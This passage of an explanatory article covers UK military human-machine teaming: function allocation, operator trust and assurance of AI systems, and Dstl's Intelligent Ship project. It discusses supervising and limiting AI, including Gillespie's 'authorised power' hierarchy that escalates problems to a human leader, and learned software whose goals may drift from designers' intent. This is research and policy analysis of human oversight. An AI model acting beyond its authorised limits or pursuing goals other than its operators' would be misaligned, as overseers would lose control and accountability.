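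The British Army planned to equip one light brigade with robotic systems by 2025, integrate them into brigade combat teams by 2030, and have them at every level of the division by 2035. It also kept a version of DCDC's condition, saying that people will stay at the heart of every team "until AI enables broader comprehension by machines". This test is as vague as the approach of general AI.

The Army chose the tank as its historical lesson. Britain first used tanks in 1916 to support the infantry in the kind of war it was already fighting, and they failed to win the war as expected. In 1939 the German army built a new way of fighting around them. The tank suits an argument about teams better than the battleship does, because both armies had tanks but used them differently.

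In February 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence announced plans for a Human Machine Teaming framework worth about £100 million a year for three years, to develop equipment in line with the Army's plan. A framework is a list of approved suppliers who can compete for individual orders, so the £300 million total was a ceiling, not a spending commitment. The framework opened later that year, and in April 2024 the ministry reopened it to new suppliers, with an option to extend it to March 2026. In procurement, "human-machine teaming" had come to mean buying and trying out robots. The framework had four categories: hardware, software, professional and technical services, and enabling and networks. None was specifically for working out how people and machines should share a task, although the services category could have covered it.

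The RUSI and SCSP guide uses a stricter definition. Kaushal and colleagues developed it through workshops in London and Washington between November 2022 and February 2023, with the Ministry of Defence and the US Marine Corps's Warfighting Lab as partners. They define teaming as requiring a feedback loop that changes the behaviour of both the person and the machine. A drone that classifies targets by itself qualifies because the operator's orders limit what it does and its reports change what the operator does next. An artillery piece does not qualify because it produces no information or behaviour of its own for the gunner to take into account. They also exclude full autonomy, in which people only design and start the system, but expect teaming to be a step towards greater autonomy.

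The idea has since influenced the design of whole forces. According to the UK Defence Journal's *British forces to adopt hybrid high low force mix*, the Strategic Defence Review of 2025 proposed an army mix of 20% crewed systems, 40% reusable drones and 40% single-use munitions, with the crewed systems controlling the rest. The House of Lords Library reports in a 2026 briefing that, under the review, all three services would operate a mix of crewed and uncrewed equipment.

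### Whether the note is still current

DCDC wrote the 2018 note as a subordinate document to *Future Force Concept (JCN 1/17)* (2017), which the ministry archived in December 2023 as no longer current. The ministry has also withdrawn the note's companion on command and control, but it has not replaced the note itself. The note has had one small editorial correction, three days after publication.

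Later work has added to the 2018 note, including Walker and Smeddle's *Decision-making* (2024), the background paper on teamed decision-makers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing Command and Control* (2025) lists the note among the publications that underpin it, but does not return to its restriction to narrow AI. The 2025 publication looks only about five years ahead, compared with the 2018 note's 17, because the ministry now expects changes in technology and the operating environment to invalidate key assumptions after about 2030.

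The newer concept keeps people central to command, for their judgement, to maintain ethical boundaries and as a backup when technology fails. In 2018 DCDC mostly left error-checking to people, who were expected to catch the machine's mistakes. By 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence also wanted AI to find flaws in human staff's planning assumptions, and to interrupt their conversations when their reasoning was inconsistent.

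## Dividing work between people and machines

Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to people and which to machines. The ministry's 2025 request for machines to catch people's mistakes is a change in that allocation. Designers have argued about how to divide tasks since 1951, when a group of researchers in the United States tried to settle the question with a list. DCDC wrote its own list in 2018, even though critics had been attacking the method for more than fifty years.

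### Two lists, 67 years apart

The psychologist Paul Fitts edited the 1951 report on air traffic control, which he wrote with nine others. One page lists 11 comparisons between people and "present-day machines", six favouring people and five favouring machines. A designer who took the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and give the rest to people. Researchers nicknamed this approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". According to de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, Fitts's group was more cautious than the nickname suggests. The group wrote that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future, and that cost, training and the upkeep of skills might also matter.

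The UK Ministry of Defence covered much of the same ground in 2018:

| Ability | Who was better in the 1951 list | Who was better in the 2018 note |
|---|---|---|
| Improvising | People | People |
| Exercising judgement | People | People, especially where the context is ambiguous |
| Recognising patterns in sights and sounds | People | People, though machines were starting to win at image recognition |
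| Storing a lot of information and finding the relevant part | People | Machines, if the data are structured |
| Calculation and deduction | Machines | Machines |
| Routine, repetitive work | Machines | Machines |
| Precise physical work | Machines | Machines in factories, people where the job depends on touch |

The other four statements from 1951 have no close match in the note. They are that people are better at sensing faint light or sound and at inductive reasoning (working from particular cases to a general rule), and that machines are better at holding information briefly before erasing it and at doing many things at once.

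In 1951 people were better than machines at storing information, because computers ran on vacuum tubes and could hold very little. Machines are now better at it. By 2011 de Winter and Dodou could also list chess, face recognition, lip-reading and general-knowledge questions as tasks that machines did better, at least under some conditions.

Even when it was new, DCDC's list could not settle who should do a whole job, because it rates abilities separately. It puts driving among the things machines do well and understanding a road scene among the things they do badly. Both could be true of 2018 if "driving" means steering and braking, but anyone who drives also has to understand the road scene. Fitts had lost faith in his own list by 1962, when he called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

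### Tasks with clear rules

DCDC's rule of thumb is that the clearer a task's rules, measures of success and recognisable features, the more likely it is that engineers can build a machine to do it. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to whether it can be automated. DCDC's examples of automatable work include accounting, insurance estimates and medical diagnosis, all of which tend to be well paid, whereas waiting on tables and caring for the elderly are proving difficult to automate. Similarly, a soldier can open doors, climb ladders and shift debris without thinking, in a building where a robot would get stuck.

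By 1962, Fitts had noticed that this rule is awkward for teams, because it implies that the human side of the list should shrink as scientists learn more. If they understand how a person performs a function well enough to model it mathematically, engineers should be able to build something that performs it at least as well. People would then keep only the functions that scientists do not yet understand. De Winter and Dodou reply that the 1951 list gave people abilities that nobody could describe in mechanical terms, such as inductive reasoning. They acknowledge in the same article that machine learning has since brought inductive reasoning to computers, which weakens their example.

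Machine learning also weakened DCDC's rule. Nobody can write exact rules for telling a tank from a tractor in a photograph, but a neural network can learn the differences from thousands of labelled pictures. The programmer still needs to know which answers are right, so the part of the rule about measuring success has lasted better than the part about rules. A chess program can learn from millions of games because each one has a definite result. Training a machine to decide which vans to let through a checkpoint is much harder, because the soldiers there may never find out whether they were right.

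### The jobs left over for people

DCDC rejected the common approach it described as "automate what you can, leave the humans to fill in the remainder". It thought this would produce cheap but less resilient systems, because people and machines both have to adapt when conditions change. It cited no evidence for this, but Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) had made the case in detail 35 years earlier.

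Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about control rooms in the process industries. She pointed out that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible, then leave those operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. These tasks have little in common, and the designer may not have thought about how to help people with them. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

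Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice. An expert who has spent months watching screens may handle the plant like a beginner, overshooting the target and then overcorrecting. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge reported that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in suddenly has no time to do this.

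Monitoring is no easier, since vigilance studies found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but someone then has to notice when the alarm stops working.

Bainbridge considered it more serious that companies often install automatic control because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. She called this checking "an impossible task" when designers had brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

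DCDC complained that machines do not degrade gracefully, but Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a system that compensates for a fault can hide the fault from the operator until it is out of control. By her reasoning, a drone whose navigation slowly drifts is harder to supervise than one that stops suddenly.

Bainbridge's remedies included regular hands-on control, practice in simulators and, if necessary, "alarms on alarms". She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely practise on the real equipment. DCDC, by contrast, hoped that automating work with data would bring "significant staff efficiencies". It warned, much as Bainbridge had, that the forces must keep their understanding of the processes they automate, but did not say who would pay for the practice.

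Fitts's group had anticipated much of this. They urged "great caution" in assuming that people could monitor complex machines and take over after a breakdown, and they expected pilots who relied on the autopilot to lose some of their manual skill. Some designers used the report's list but ignored these more important warnings.

### How automation changes the job

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that a cleverer division of tasks would not solve the problems Bainbridge described, because the lists rest on the assumption that a machine can take over a task without changing anything else. They thought automation transforms the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. They wanted designers to ask how to make people and machines "get along together" instead of asking who does what.

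*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) gives an example from an older study of operating theatres, where a new monitoring system created work for technicians that no designer had allocated to them. Anaesthetic teams used the system to monitor patients on heart-lung bypass. To let the team follow rapid changes in blood pressure, technicians had to plug in the cables, label every channel, zero the sensors and choose which channels would appear in a particular window before each operation. The team came to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to set it up again every time.

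De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory about what engineers automate, not as a manual. The theory fits practice quite well, since in aircraft, cars and robots, machines mostly do the routine work while people diagnose problems and plan. De Winter and Dodou also complain that theories of human-machine partnership do not tell a designer whether to automate a given function, and are so general that evidence can hardly count against them.

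This complaint is fair, because "get along together" does not answer a buyer's question about whether a drone needs an autopilot. But Dekker and Woods are right that fitting one changes the pilot's job, even if designers cannot do without allocation altogether. The buyer needs to find out what the new job is before deciding how many pilots to train.

### Designing for interdependence

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, tried to turn the idea of partnership into a method that engineers could use. They start from interdependence, meaning the relationships that people and machines rely on when they do a job together. A relationship is "hard" if the job is impossible without help, and "soft" if the job could go ahead anyway but a warning or a second opinion would improve it. They suspect that managing the soft relationships well separates great teams from good ones.

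Help also creates new needs. A blind person who depends on a guide dog to find a safe path must tell the dog where to go. Dekker and Woods would recognise this pattern, in which a remedy adds a new task.

Johnson and colleagues argue that each member of a joint activity must be able to see what the others are doing (observability), anticipate what they will do next (predictability) and influence it (directability). Hollnagel and Dekker's account of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of lacking observability. In two fatal accidents, software pushed the aircraft's nose down, and nobody had told the pilots that the software existed.

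The method uses a large table. The designer breaks the job into small tasks, then colours a cell for each possible performer and helper. For the performer, green means able to do the task alone, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means able to do only part of it, and red means unable. For the helper, green means help would improve efficiency, yellow means it would improve reliability, orange means it would be essential, and red means it would be impossible.

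If a robot can recognise a coffee mug most of the time, a designer following Fitts's list would still give the task to a person, who is better at it. The coactive table marks both the robot and the person who could help it in yellow, so the robot can look for the mug and ask the person about doubtful cases. Johnson and colleagues took some of this approach from an earlier robot that could ask its operator "Are these rocks?" and would decide for itself if no answer came in time. The approach gives the designer several workable arrangements for each task, which is useful when one member of the team is busy or broken.

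Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated disaster-response contest with 26 teams from eight countries. Such contests are realistic, but they are a poor way to isolate the value of a design method because the results depend heavily on each team's programming skill.

British researchers have since adapted the table with defence and security in mind. In *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*, Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) turned the colours into scores from 3 to 0 and proposed changing the allocation during a mission. If the best-qualified team member has lost its teammates' trust, the job can pass to the next best. They tested the idea on four software agents exploring a maze, some of which treated a red square as a prize and others as a trap. The simulation included no people, so it doesn't show how a soldier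 would react to losing a job during a patrol.

### The freestyle chess tournament

DCDC's case for teams draws on a 2005 chess tournament open to people and computers in any combination. Two amateurs using three computers won. Garry Kasparov, the grandmaster who had lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, attributed their win to their skill at "coaching" the computers to look deeply into positions. Some of their opponents understood chess far better and others had more computing power, but Kasparov concluded that a good process had outweighed both advantages.

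This was one tournament with one winning team, and Kasparov explained the result afterwards, so experiments that measure people, machines and teams separately are better evidence. The result was still surprising, because chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and by DCDC's rule a machine should have needed no help. According to Kasparov, human help was useful in 2005 because people supplied the strategy and computers the tactics.

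Computers then learned strategy too. DeepMind's AlphaZero, the program in DCDC's footnote, taught itself without human guidance. Chess engines now judge positions better than any grandmaster, and a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move. People still play with engines in correspondence chess, where they can take days over a move, and nearly all top-level games end in draws. Two strong engines would probably draw without human help, so it has become hard to tell whether the people add anything. They can still prepare openings and decide how to allocate computing time, so a little of the process that Kasparov admired remains.

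Chess no longer supports DCDC's claim. DCDC used it to caution against reading too much into a computer's victory over a person, but it is now an example of the risk of reading too much into a team's victory over a computer. This does not prove that people will stop mattering in military teams. In war, unlike in chess, a commander cannot see all of the enemy's forces, and there are no agreed rules.

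### Dividing up a surveillance mission

DCDC gives the example of a drone that watches an area, reports enemy units and otherwise stays almost silent. This example can show how quickly an allocation of tasks goes out of date. The middle column below applies the 2018 list to the mission's tasks. DCDC did not apply the list to this example itself, and some entries, such as the one for writing reports, involve judgement.

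| Task | Allocation by the 2018 list | Has AI overtaken it by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the area and decide what is worth reporting | Person | No |
| Fly there and circle | Machine | Already the machine's job |
| Fly low through difficult terrain among threats | Person | Partly |
| Watch the video for hours without losing concentration | Machine | Already the machine's job |
| Recognise vehicles in the video | Person, but only just | Yes |
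| Compare today's movements with last week's | Machine | Already the machine's job |
| Work out who is in a column of vehicles and what they will do next | Person | Partly |
| Write the report | Person | Yes |
| Decide whether a closer look is worth risking the drone | Person | No |
| Get the drone out of a tree | Person | No |

General-purpose models can now interpret pictures and write competent reports on them. Driverless taxis carry passengers through city traffic, which requires them to understand road scenes and predict human behaviour. DCDC had listed both abilities as weaknesses of machines.

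The two "partly" entries allow for the differences between a taxi and a military drone. The taxi works in a city that its owners know well, where nobody disguises vehicles to fool it. The drone is also limited to the computer it can carry, because a link to a larger one would break its radio silence and the enemy might jam it.

Of the three tasks marked "no", getting a drone out of a tree is left to people because robots are still too clumsy to do it. The other two, choosing an area to watch and deciding whether to risk going closer, are left to people because someone must be responsible for them. A current model could suggest an area or estimate the risk, and might do it well, but DCDC holds that risk "will remain a human responsibility", and a commander has to answer for the choice.

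The updated allocation leaves the operator with very little to do between giving the order and receiving a report, possibly days later. Bainbridge warned about this arrangement. When the drone reports a column of vehicles, the operator has to make an important decision with no recent experience of the area.

A coactive designer would look for useful soft dependencies. The drone might send a few still pictures a day of vehicles it could not identify, and carry on if nobody replied. The operator would catch some mistakes and stay familiar with the valley, but the enemy would have a few more transmissions to detect.

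### Whether a fixed division can last

A fixed list of what people and machines each do better will go out of date if machines keep improving. Fitts's group and DCDC both knew this and limited their lists to the machines of their day. DCDC's defenders can also argue that it never proposed a fixed division of work. Variable autonomy was meant to let the division change with circumstances.

The reply works well for changes during a mission but less well for improvements over several years, because the operator can only choose between settings designed earlier around a particular view of which tasks people do better. If the machine has since become better at an important task, following DCDC's advice to keep people on the important tasks means giving it to the worse performer.

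Johnson and colleagues worked on adjustable autonomy for years before proposing coactive design, and found that the main difficulty was knowing what to adjust and when. One change can disrupt other parts of the job. If the drone takes over navigation, for example, the operator no longer has a reason to study the map, but may need to know the ground an hour later.

Elsewhere in the note, DCDC proposes a better answer, which is constant experiments and training with real users. People would learn what the system can and cannot do, and engineers would use the results to improve it. The forces could then retest the division of work after every major software update, one function at a time. This would be expensive, and operators would have to keep learning their jobs, but the division of work would at least be based on existing machines.

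Some parts of the division could stay fixed if they depend on responsibility rather than ability. Parliament or a commander can reserve a decision for a person even when a machine would decide better. This protects the person's authority but may not protect their influence. For example, if software has done all the watching, comparing and summarising, an operator deciding whether to send a drone closer relies on it for nearly every reason to say yes or no.

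## What makes a machine trustworthy to its team

An operator who gets nearly all their information from software has to judge how much of it to believe. Researchers use three terms here that are easy to confuse. Trust is the operator's attitude, which Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines as the attitude that someone or something "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Trustworthiness is how far the machine deserves that trust, and assurance is the organised evidence that it does. Dstl's short guide *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes assurance as "a compelling case for the trustworthiness of the system".

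Trust, trustworthiness and assurance can each exist without the others. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted an automated navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. The system did not deserve their trust, and no sound evidence could have shown that it did. An excellent drone from an unknown company would be trustworthy even if nobody had tested it and no soldier would fly it. Assurance can also exist alone, because Dstl warns that it guarantees nothing. A drone might arrive with a thick file of test results from a simulator that represented the wrong terrain, and soldiers who had watched it fail in a forest would be right to refuse to use it.

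### The four factors in the 2018 note

DCDC, the UK Ministry of Defence's think tank, expected the use of AI to depend on what people trust machines to do as well as on what the machines can do. It cited a 2003 study of drone control to show how trust affects the number of operators a force needs. When one person controls many machines, a fall in reliability quickly reduces trust in the whole system. Distrust gives the operator more mental work, so the force needs more operators.

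DCDC named four "fundamental factors" that affect trust:

| Factor | DCDC's explanation | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical understanding | People are more comfortable with a system when they understand how it works | In the person, although some machines are easier to understand |
| Predictability | People gain confidence when they can consistently anticipate what a system will do | In both, since the machine has to be consistent and the person has to learn the pattern |
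| Familiarity | People gain confidence by often seeing a system work | In the person |
| Context | Trust and effectiveness depend on the circumstances, as when drivers take more care on icy roads | In the situation, which affects both |

Of the factors on the list, only predictability is even partly a property of the machine. DCDC presented the list as an account of why people come to trust things, and it is a reasonable one, but it is much less useful as a guide to when they should. After a hundred uneventful patrols with a robot, a soldier will feel comfortable with it but may know nothing about how it would behave in a different country.

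DCDC's entry on predictability also mentions the system's tolerance of faults and bad data, which is a property of the machine and perhaps the most useful item in the list. The sentence is ambiguous, though. Krause (2021), in *Trusted autonomous systems in defence*, a policy review published by King's College London, took it to mean that growing confidence might "allow for relaxing error and fault tolerances". A machine that copes well with faults deserves more confidence, but accepting more faults because people have become confident would be dangerous.

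### Ability, integrity and benevolence

None of the four factors concerns the machine's goals, although the other party's goals are one of the main questions in research on trust between people. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. They argued that predictability is not enough for trust. A manager who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but this makes staff less willing to report it.

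Lee and See matched the three grounds for trust in Mayer and colleagues' model with three grounds for trusting automation:

| Trust in a person | Trust in automation |
|---|---|
| Ability: the person has the skills for the job | Performance: what the automation does, and how reliably |
| Integrity: the person keeps to principles that the other party accepts | Process: how the automation works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation |
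| Benevolence: the person's intentions match the other party's | Purpose: why designers built the automation, and whether people are using it for that |

The last pair, benevolence and purpose, is the loosest match. Benevolence concerns the trusted party's own intentions, whereas purpose concerns the designers' intentions. Substituting purpose for benevolence makes sense for an autopilot, which has no aims of its own. Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for parties that seem to act with a will, and few pilots would describe an autopilot that way. The substitution works less well for software that learns from data, because the goals it effectively pursues may differ from those its designers intended.

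Teaming research mostly measures performance, with some attention to process. *Trusted Partners*, a review of American military research by CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, treats trust as essentially confidence in a system's reliability and its ability to accomplish defined tasks. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), including Gavin Pearson of Dstl, deliberately narrowed trust to a person's belief that the outputs are correct or useful for their current goals. In *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams*, Gillespie (2022) used Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust but took the definition of trustworthiness from an American engineering framework, where it means the likelihood that a system "performs according to designed behavior". The engineering definition leaves out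 benevolence, which is part of Mayer and colleagues' account.

One likely reason is that performance is easier to score. An experimenter can count correct answers and ask operators how they think the machine works, but has no equally simple way to test whether the machine's aims match the operators'. The British engineering company Frazer-Nash does, however, include benevolence and integrity in its categories of trustworthiness, alongside accuracy, privacy and availability.

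Leaving out purpose may also make trust more fragile. Lee and See reviewed research on personal relationships and concluded that trust is volatile when it has only one basis. It is less fragile when it comes from understanding the other party's motives than when it comes only from reliable performance. A soldier who trusts a drone only because it has always worked has little reason to keep trusting it after it first fails.

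### When a familiar system becomes less reliable

Calibrated trust means relying on a machine as much as its reliability in the present situation justifies. Lee and See describe two failures of calibration: overtrust, which leads people to misuse automation, and distrust, which leads them to reject automation that would have helped.

Suppose a system for identifying vehicles is right 95% of the time in training, but only 70% of the time after the unit moves to a theatre with different vehicles, weather and camouflage. Its mistakes in every 200 identifications rise from about 10 to about 60. An operator who relies on familiarity accepts all 200 and still expects 10 mistakes.

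Keeping score may not help much if the operator judges the system on its whole history. After 1,000 identifications in training and 100 in the new theatre, the system has been right about 1,020 times out of 1,100, or 93%. In Lee and See's terms, this operator's trust has low "temporal specificity", because it follows the long-term average and misses the recent change. Looking only at recent results works much better. The chance of ten correct answers in a row is about 60% for a system that is 95% reliable, but under 3% for one that is 70% reliable. The operator would soon suspect a problem if somebody reported which identifications were wrong, but on a surveillance mission often nobody knows.

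Even an operator who knows the new figure is 70% cannot tell which 60 of the 200 identifications to reject. If the operator is right 85% of the time when working alone, ignoring the machine in the new theatre would halve the mistakes to 30, although deferring to it was sensible in training. A machine that flagged its uncertain identifications would be better still. If it flagged 80 of the 200, including 50 of its 60 mistakes, the operator could accept the other 120 and check the 80 personally. That would leave 10 mistakes among those accepted and about 12 among those checked, or 22 in total. This estimate is slightly optimistic because it assumes that the operator does as well on the flagged vehicles as on the rest, when some, such as a lorry under a net, are hard for people to recognise too.

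### Explanations and uncertainty

Tomsett and colleagues, who worked in a British and American research alliance on coalition operations, wanted machines that would help people judge, case by case, how much to trust them. The US Army Research Laboratory and the Ministry of Defence sponsored a related paper from the same research group, *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (2020).

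Trust based on familiarity is hard to build in a coalition. According to Tomsett and colleagues, allies may assemble a force quickly, and an analyst may have to use another country's software without having trained on it. The software learned from data on earlier operations, which may not match the new one. There is little time to label new data, the enemy may tamper with it, and an unreliable network changes which tools are available from hour to hour. The analyst has to decide how far to trust each output without a long record of the software's performance.

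Tomsett and colleagues propose that the software should explain its answers and show how uncertain it is. They illustrate this with a neural network that identifies enemy vehicles from a camera. In one case, the network's explanation highlights a vehicle's camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints several patterns on all kinds of vehicle, so the pattern is poor evidence and the answer may be wrong. In another case, a vehicle has a new pattern that was not in the training data. An explanation could be meaningless here because the network has learned nothing about such vehicles, but a warning of high uncertainty would help the analyst.

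The type of uncertainty matters too. More data can reduce "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, but not "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from chance or an ambiguous picture. In one method that Tomsett and colleagues discuss, the network scores the evidence for each possible answer. Scores of 50 for a tank and 50 for a lorry amount to even odds, as do scores of 1 and 1. But the first pair means that the network has plenty of relevant evidence and the picture could show either vehicle, while the second means that it has almost no basis for an answer. An analyst might want a sharper photograph in the first case and a different source in the second.

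This article makes a proposal but reports no experiment, and Tomsett and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived". They acknowledge that some methods for explaining neural networks fail basic checks, that estimates of epistemic uncertainty are hard to validate, and that people are bad at reasoning with probabilities. Explanations can also make people trust a machine too much. The camouflage explanation worked because the analyst knew something that the network did not. An analyst without that knowledge might have found the explanation reassuring.

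Driving studies provide some experimental support. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* describes an experiment with automated cars in which people who could see how uncertain the system was spent more time on other tasks, yet took over faster when they had to. The paper also cites a study in which telling people the probability of a malfunction beforehand prevented the temporary loss of trust that a malfunction would otherwise have caused. These results are encouraging, but neither study included adversaries trying to fool the software, for example by painting cars.

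The coalition work does address purpose briefly. Tomsett and colleagues point out that the vehicle network learned to identify types of vehicle, whereas the analyst wants to know how dangerous the enemy force is. They hope that explanations will expose mismatches like this. This is a modest version of the problem, since the network was just trained on a narrower question than the analyst's.

### Limiting what a machine may do

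Gillespie, an engineer at University College London, tries to reduce how much trust a team leader needs. Gillespie starts from the legal requirement that an enquiry must be able to trace every decision and action to an identifiable person or post in the organisation that used or supplied the system. Gillespie proposes a hierarchy with a human leader at the top. The interface sits below the leader, followed by a manager that distributes tasks, managers for single tasks, and finally the vehicles, sensors and other resources. Each unit, or "node", may act only within its "authorised power", which is the range of actions it may take without asking the node above.

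A node with a new task works out several plans, predicts the consequences of each and ranks them. Before acting, it checks whether the best plan is within its authorised power and, if not, tries the next one. If no plan qualifies, the node goes into a safe state and alerts the node above, which looks for a solution within its own wider limits. A problem that no machine is authorised to solve eventually reaches the human leader. Machine learning can contribute to the predictions and rankings, but Gillespie excludes it from authorising and starting actions.

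One of Gillespie's examples is a robot that cares for an elderly person at home. If the person refuses an approved medicine, as is their legal right, the robot may offer it again five minutes later. After several refusals, it has to alert someone who can make a medical judgement.

Mayer and colleagues observed that people can cooperate without trust when outside controls remove most of the risk. Gillespie's limits are controls of this kind. The pilot's contracts in the Cognitive Cockpit were similar controls for single tasks, but Gillespie applies controls to a whole team and adds a route for passing problems upwards.

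The article is a design argument and reports no trial. A node checks the consequences it predicts against its limits, and those predictions may come from learned software. If a drone wrongly predicts that a landing site will be empty, landing there will seem to be within its powers. Gillespie also acknowledges that somebody has to translate "reasonable", a legal and social term, into fixed technical limits. If nodes refer too many trivial problems to the leader, the leader will stop trusting them.

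Some leaders may still distrust a node after seeing how it reaches its decisions. Gillespie proposes letting them change the node's authorised power so that it must refer its more doubtful actions to a person. This approach does not depend on persuading leaders to trust the node.

### Whether reluctance is a problem to cure

The 2018 note instead encourages efforts to increase trust, since a lack of it could limit what the armed forces gain from machines. Krause found that trust in autonomous systems was "underdeveloped" in the forces and recommended long-term engagement to close the "trust gaps". But the same review, which was desk research drawing mostly on policy reports, also found that hardly anyone had studied what service personnel think, so Krause made the recommendation before there was much research on whether or why they lacked trust.

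The main exception was an Australian survey of officer cadets and midshipmen, who rated the importance of 13 considerations on a five-point scale. Krause reports that worries about safety and accurate target identification reduced their trust, while lower operating costs seemed to matter little. The researchers recommended "acclimatisation training" at every level of officer training, tactical training with robots, and more freedom for company-sized units to experiment in war games. Tactical training and experiments would be useful even if they made the cadets trust the machines less. But "acclimatisation" suggests that the cadets are the ones who need to change, although future officers ought to worry about safety and accuracy.

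Krause warns that people may trust a machine too much if it has more freedom than its abilities justify, and that a capable machine is wasted if it has too little. Krause also expects troops in combat to prefer slower equipment that always works to a new gadget that might not, which seems sensible.

Reluctance to rely on a machine can be a mistake. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of the benefits. Forecasting studies reviewed by Tomsett and colleagues found that people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same errors. A soldier who stops using a good mine detector after one false alarm could be killed by a mine it would have detected.

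Obvious AI errors sometimes improve people's calibration over time, according to *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*. Baber and colleagues' maze simulation also made use of distrust, since an agent that had lost its teammates' trust could lose its job to the next best agent. Trusting people can still be attentive. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, compared with 18.7% for the others. Soldiers need to trust the right outputs, and a campaign to make them generally more trusting or more suspicious would not address that.

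A unit could find out whether its operators are right to distrust the machine by recording when they overrule it. Suppose the machine is wrong 30% of the time in a new theatre, and operators overrule 40 of its 200 identifications. If they chose at random, they would catch about 12 mistakes. If they catch 30, they can often tell when the machine is wrong, and engineers should ask what they noticed. If they catch only four, they need better training or a better display. The unit would have to establish the vehicles' true identities afterwards, which is expensive, but it cannot judge the operators' decisions without them.

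Some researchers doubt that designers can produce trust. Tate, in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written for an American defence research institute, argues that trust takes several forms and that designers cannot "build in" any important one. Gillespie's design is compatible with this view if it is read as building in limits and leaving decisions about trust to the leader. *Principles into Practice* summarises work by Roff and Danks, who think that autonomous weapons require something like trust between people. In their view, such trust is hard to develop because the way the forces buy and introduce equipment leaves operators with little understanding of it. They recommend more transparent weapons, continuous assessment, and training to help operators understand how the weapons make decisions.

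In its assurance guidance, Dstl warns that without enough assurance the forces may use a system too soon, while it is unsafe, or too late, after missing opportunities. The way to overcome reluctance to use a system is to gather evidence, including unfavourable evidence. Testers should try to make the system misbehave, and if they find nothing wrong, they "probably haven't looked hard enough". Dstl also values information from a system's use in service, which could include a record of how often operators overruled it and why.

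Under the guidance, the 95% figure does not carry over to the new theatre. Dstl explains that test results give confidence only for the kind of data tested, so nobody should expect a vehicle designed for American interstates to drive well on British country roads. The assurance case should state where the system is meant to work, and engineers should include ways of detecting when it is somewhere else. Dstl says the assurance case should also contain the evidence from the new theatre that an operator would ask for before relying on the system.

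Dstl also pays more attention to purpose than most of the teaming research. It separates verification (whether engineers built the system correctly) from validation (whether they built the right system). It explains that designers express what they want partly through the training examples and the loss function, the formula that scores the software's answers during training. Mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph sign is much worse than most errors, so if the formula treats all errors as equal, the software can score well and still be dangerous.

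These checks depend on how well designers state what they want, and Dstl concedes that requirements for autonomous systems are often vague. It has no general answer to how much assurance is enough. The ministry has had binding rules on dependable AI since November 2024, but in 2021 Dstl advised arguing each case separately. Where nobody can make a convincing argument, Dstl suggests controlling safety with technology that does not use AI. For the vehicle-recognition system, a simple lock could stop identifications from reaching a weapon until testers have measured the system's accuracy in the new theatre.

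## Dstl's Intelligent Ship experiments

Dstl's assurance guidance called for evidence of how a system behaves in the conditions it will meet in service. Intelligent Ship, a research project that began in 2019, was Dstl's fullest attempt to gather this evidence about a whole team. Contractors linked about ten AI programs on a simulated warship, and experienced naval officers used them to carry out a mission. The officers felt less rushed when the programs passed information directly to one another, but they seemed to lose some awareness of the situation and to trust the system less.

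### The problem on board

The people who command a frigate or destroyer work in two or three separate places: the operations room, the bridge and the machinery control spaces. A missile attack involves all of them. The operations room team identifies the missile and chooses a weapon. The bridge team may have to turn the ship, without hitting anything, to give that weapon a clear line of fire. The engineers have to supply the power. If the missile gets through, somebody has to work out which equipment still works.

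In its *Competition document* (2019), DASA described command teams who take in data from many unconnected sources, decide what matters and pass it on to colleagues elsewhere in the ship. Much of this information travels by voice. DASA warned that more data could confuse teams and slow their decisions, just as faster threats were leaving them less time. The Navy copes by using large, highly trained crews. DASA asked bidders to start from a "clean sheet" and to treat people and automation as "equal partners".

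In *The UK's Intelligent Ship project* (2022), a conference paper by Dstl and its contractors, Tate, Purvis and colleagues write that they wanted to find the best use of both human and machine intelligence, and that smaller crews were deliberately not the aim. They chose a ship because it is complicated but self-contained.

### From sensor to decision

The basic unit of the design was the "agent for decision-making". In the *Competition document* (2020) for the second phase, DASA allowed an agent to be an AI program, a person or a mix of the two, and it hoped that people and programs might swap roles as the workload changed. This went further than the 2018 concept note, which sorted tasks by what people and machines each do better. Tate and colleagues ended up using the term for any group that makes a decision together. They describe four such groups:

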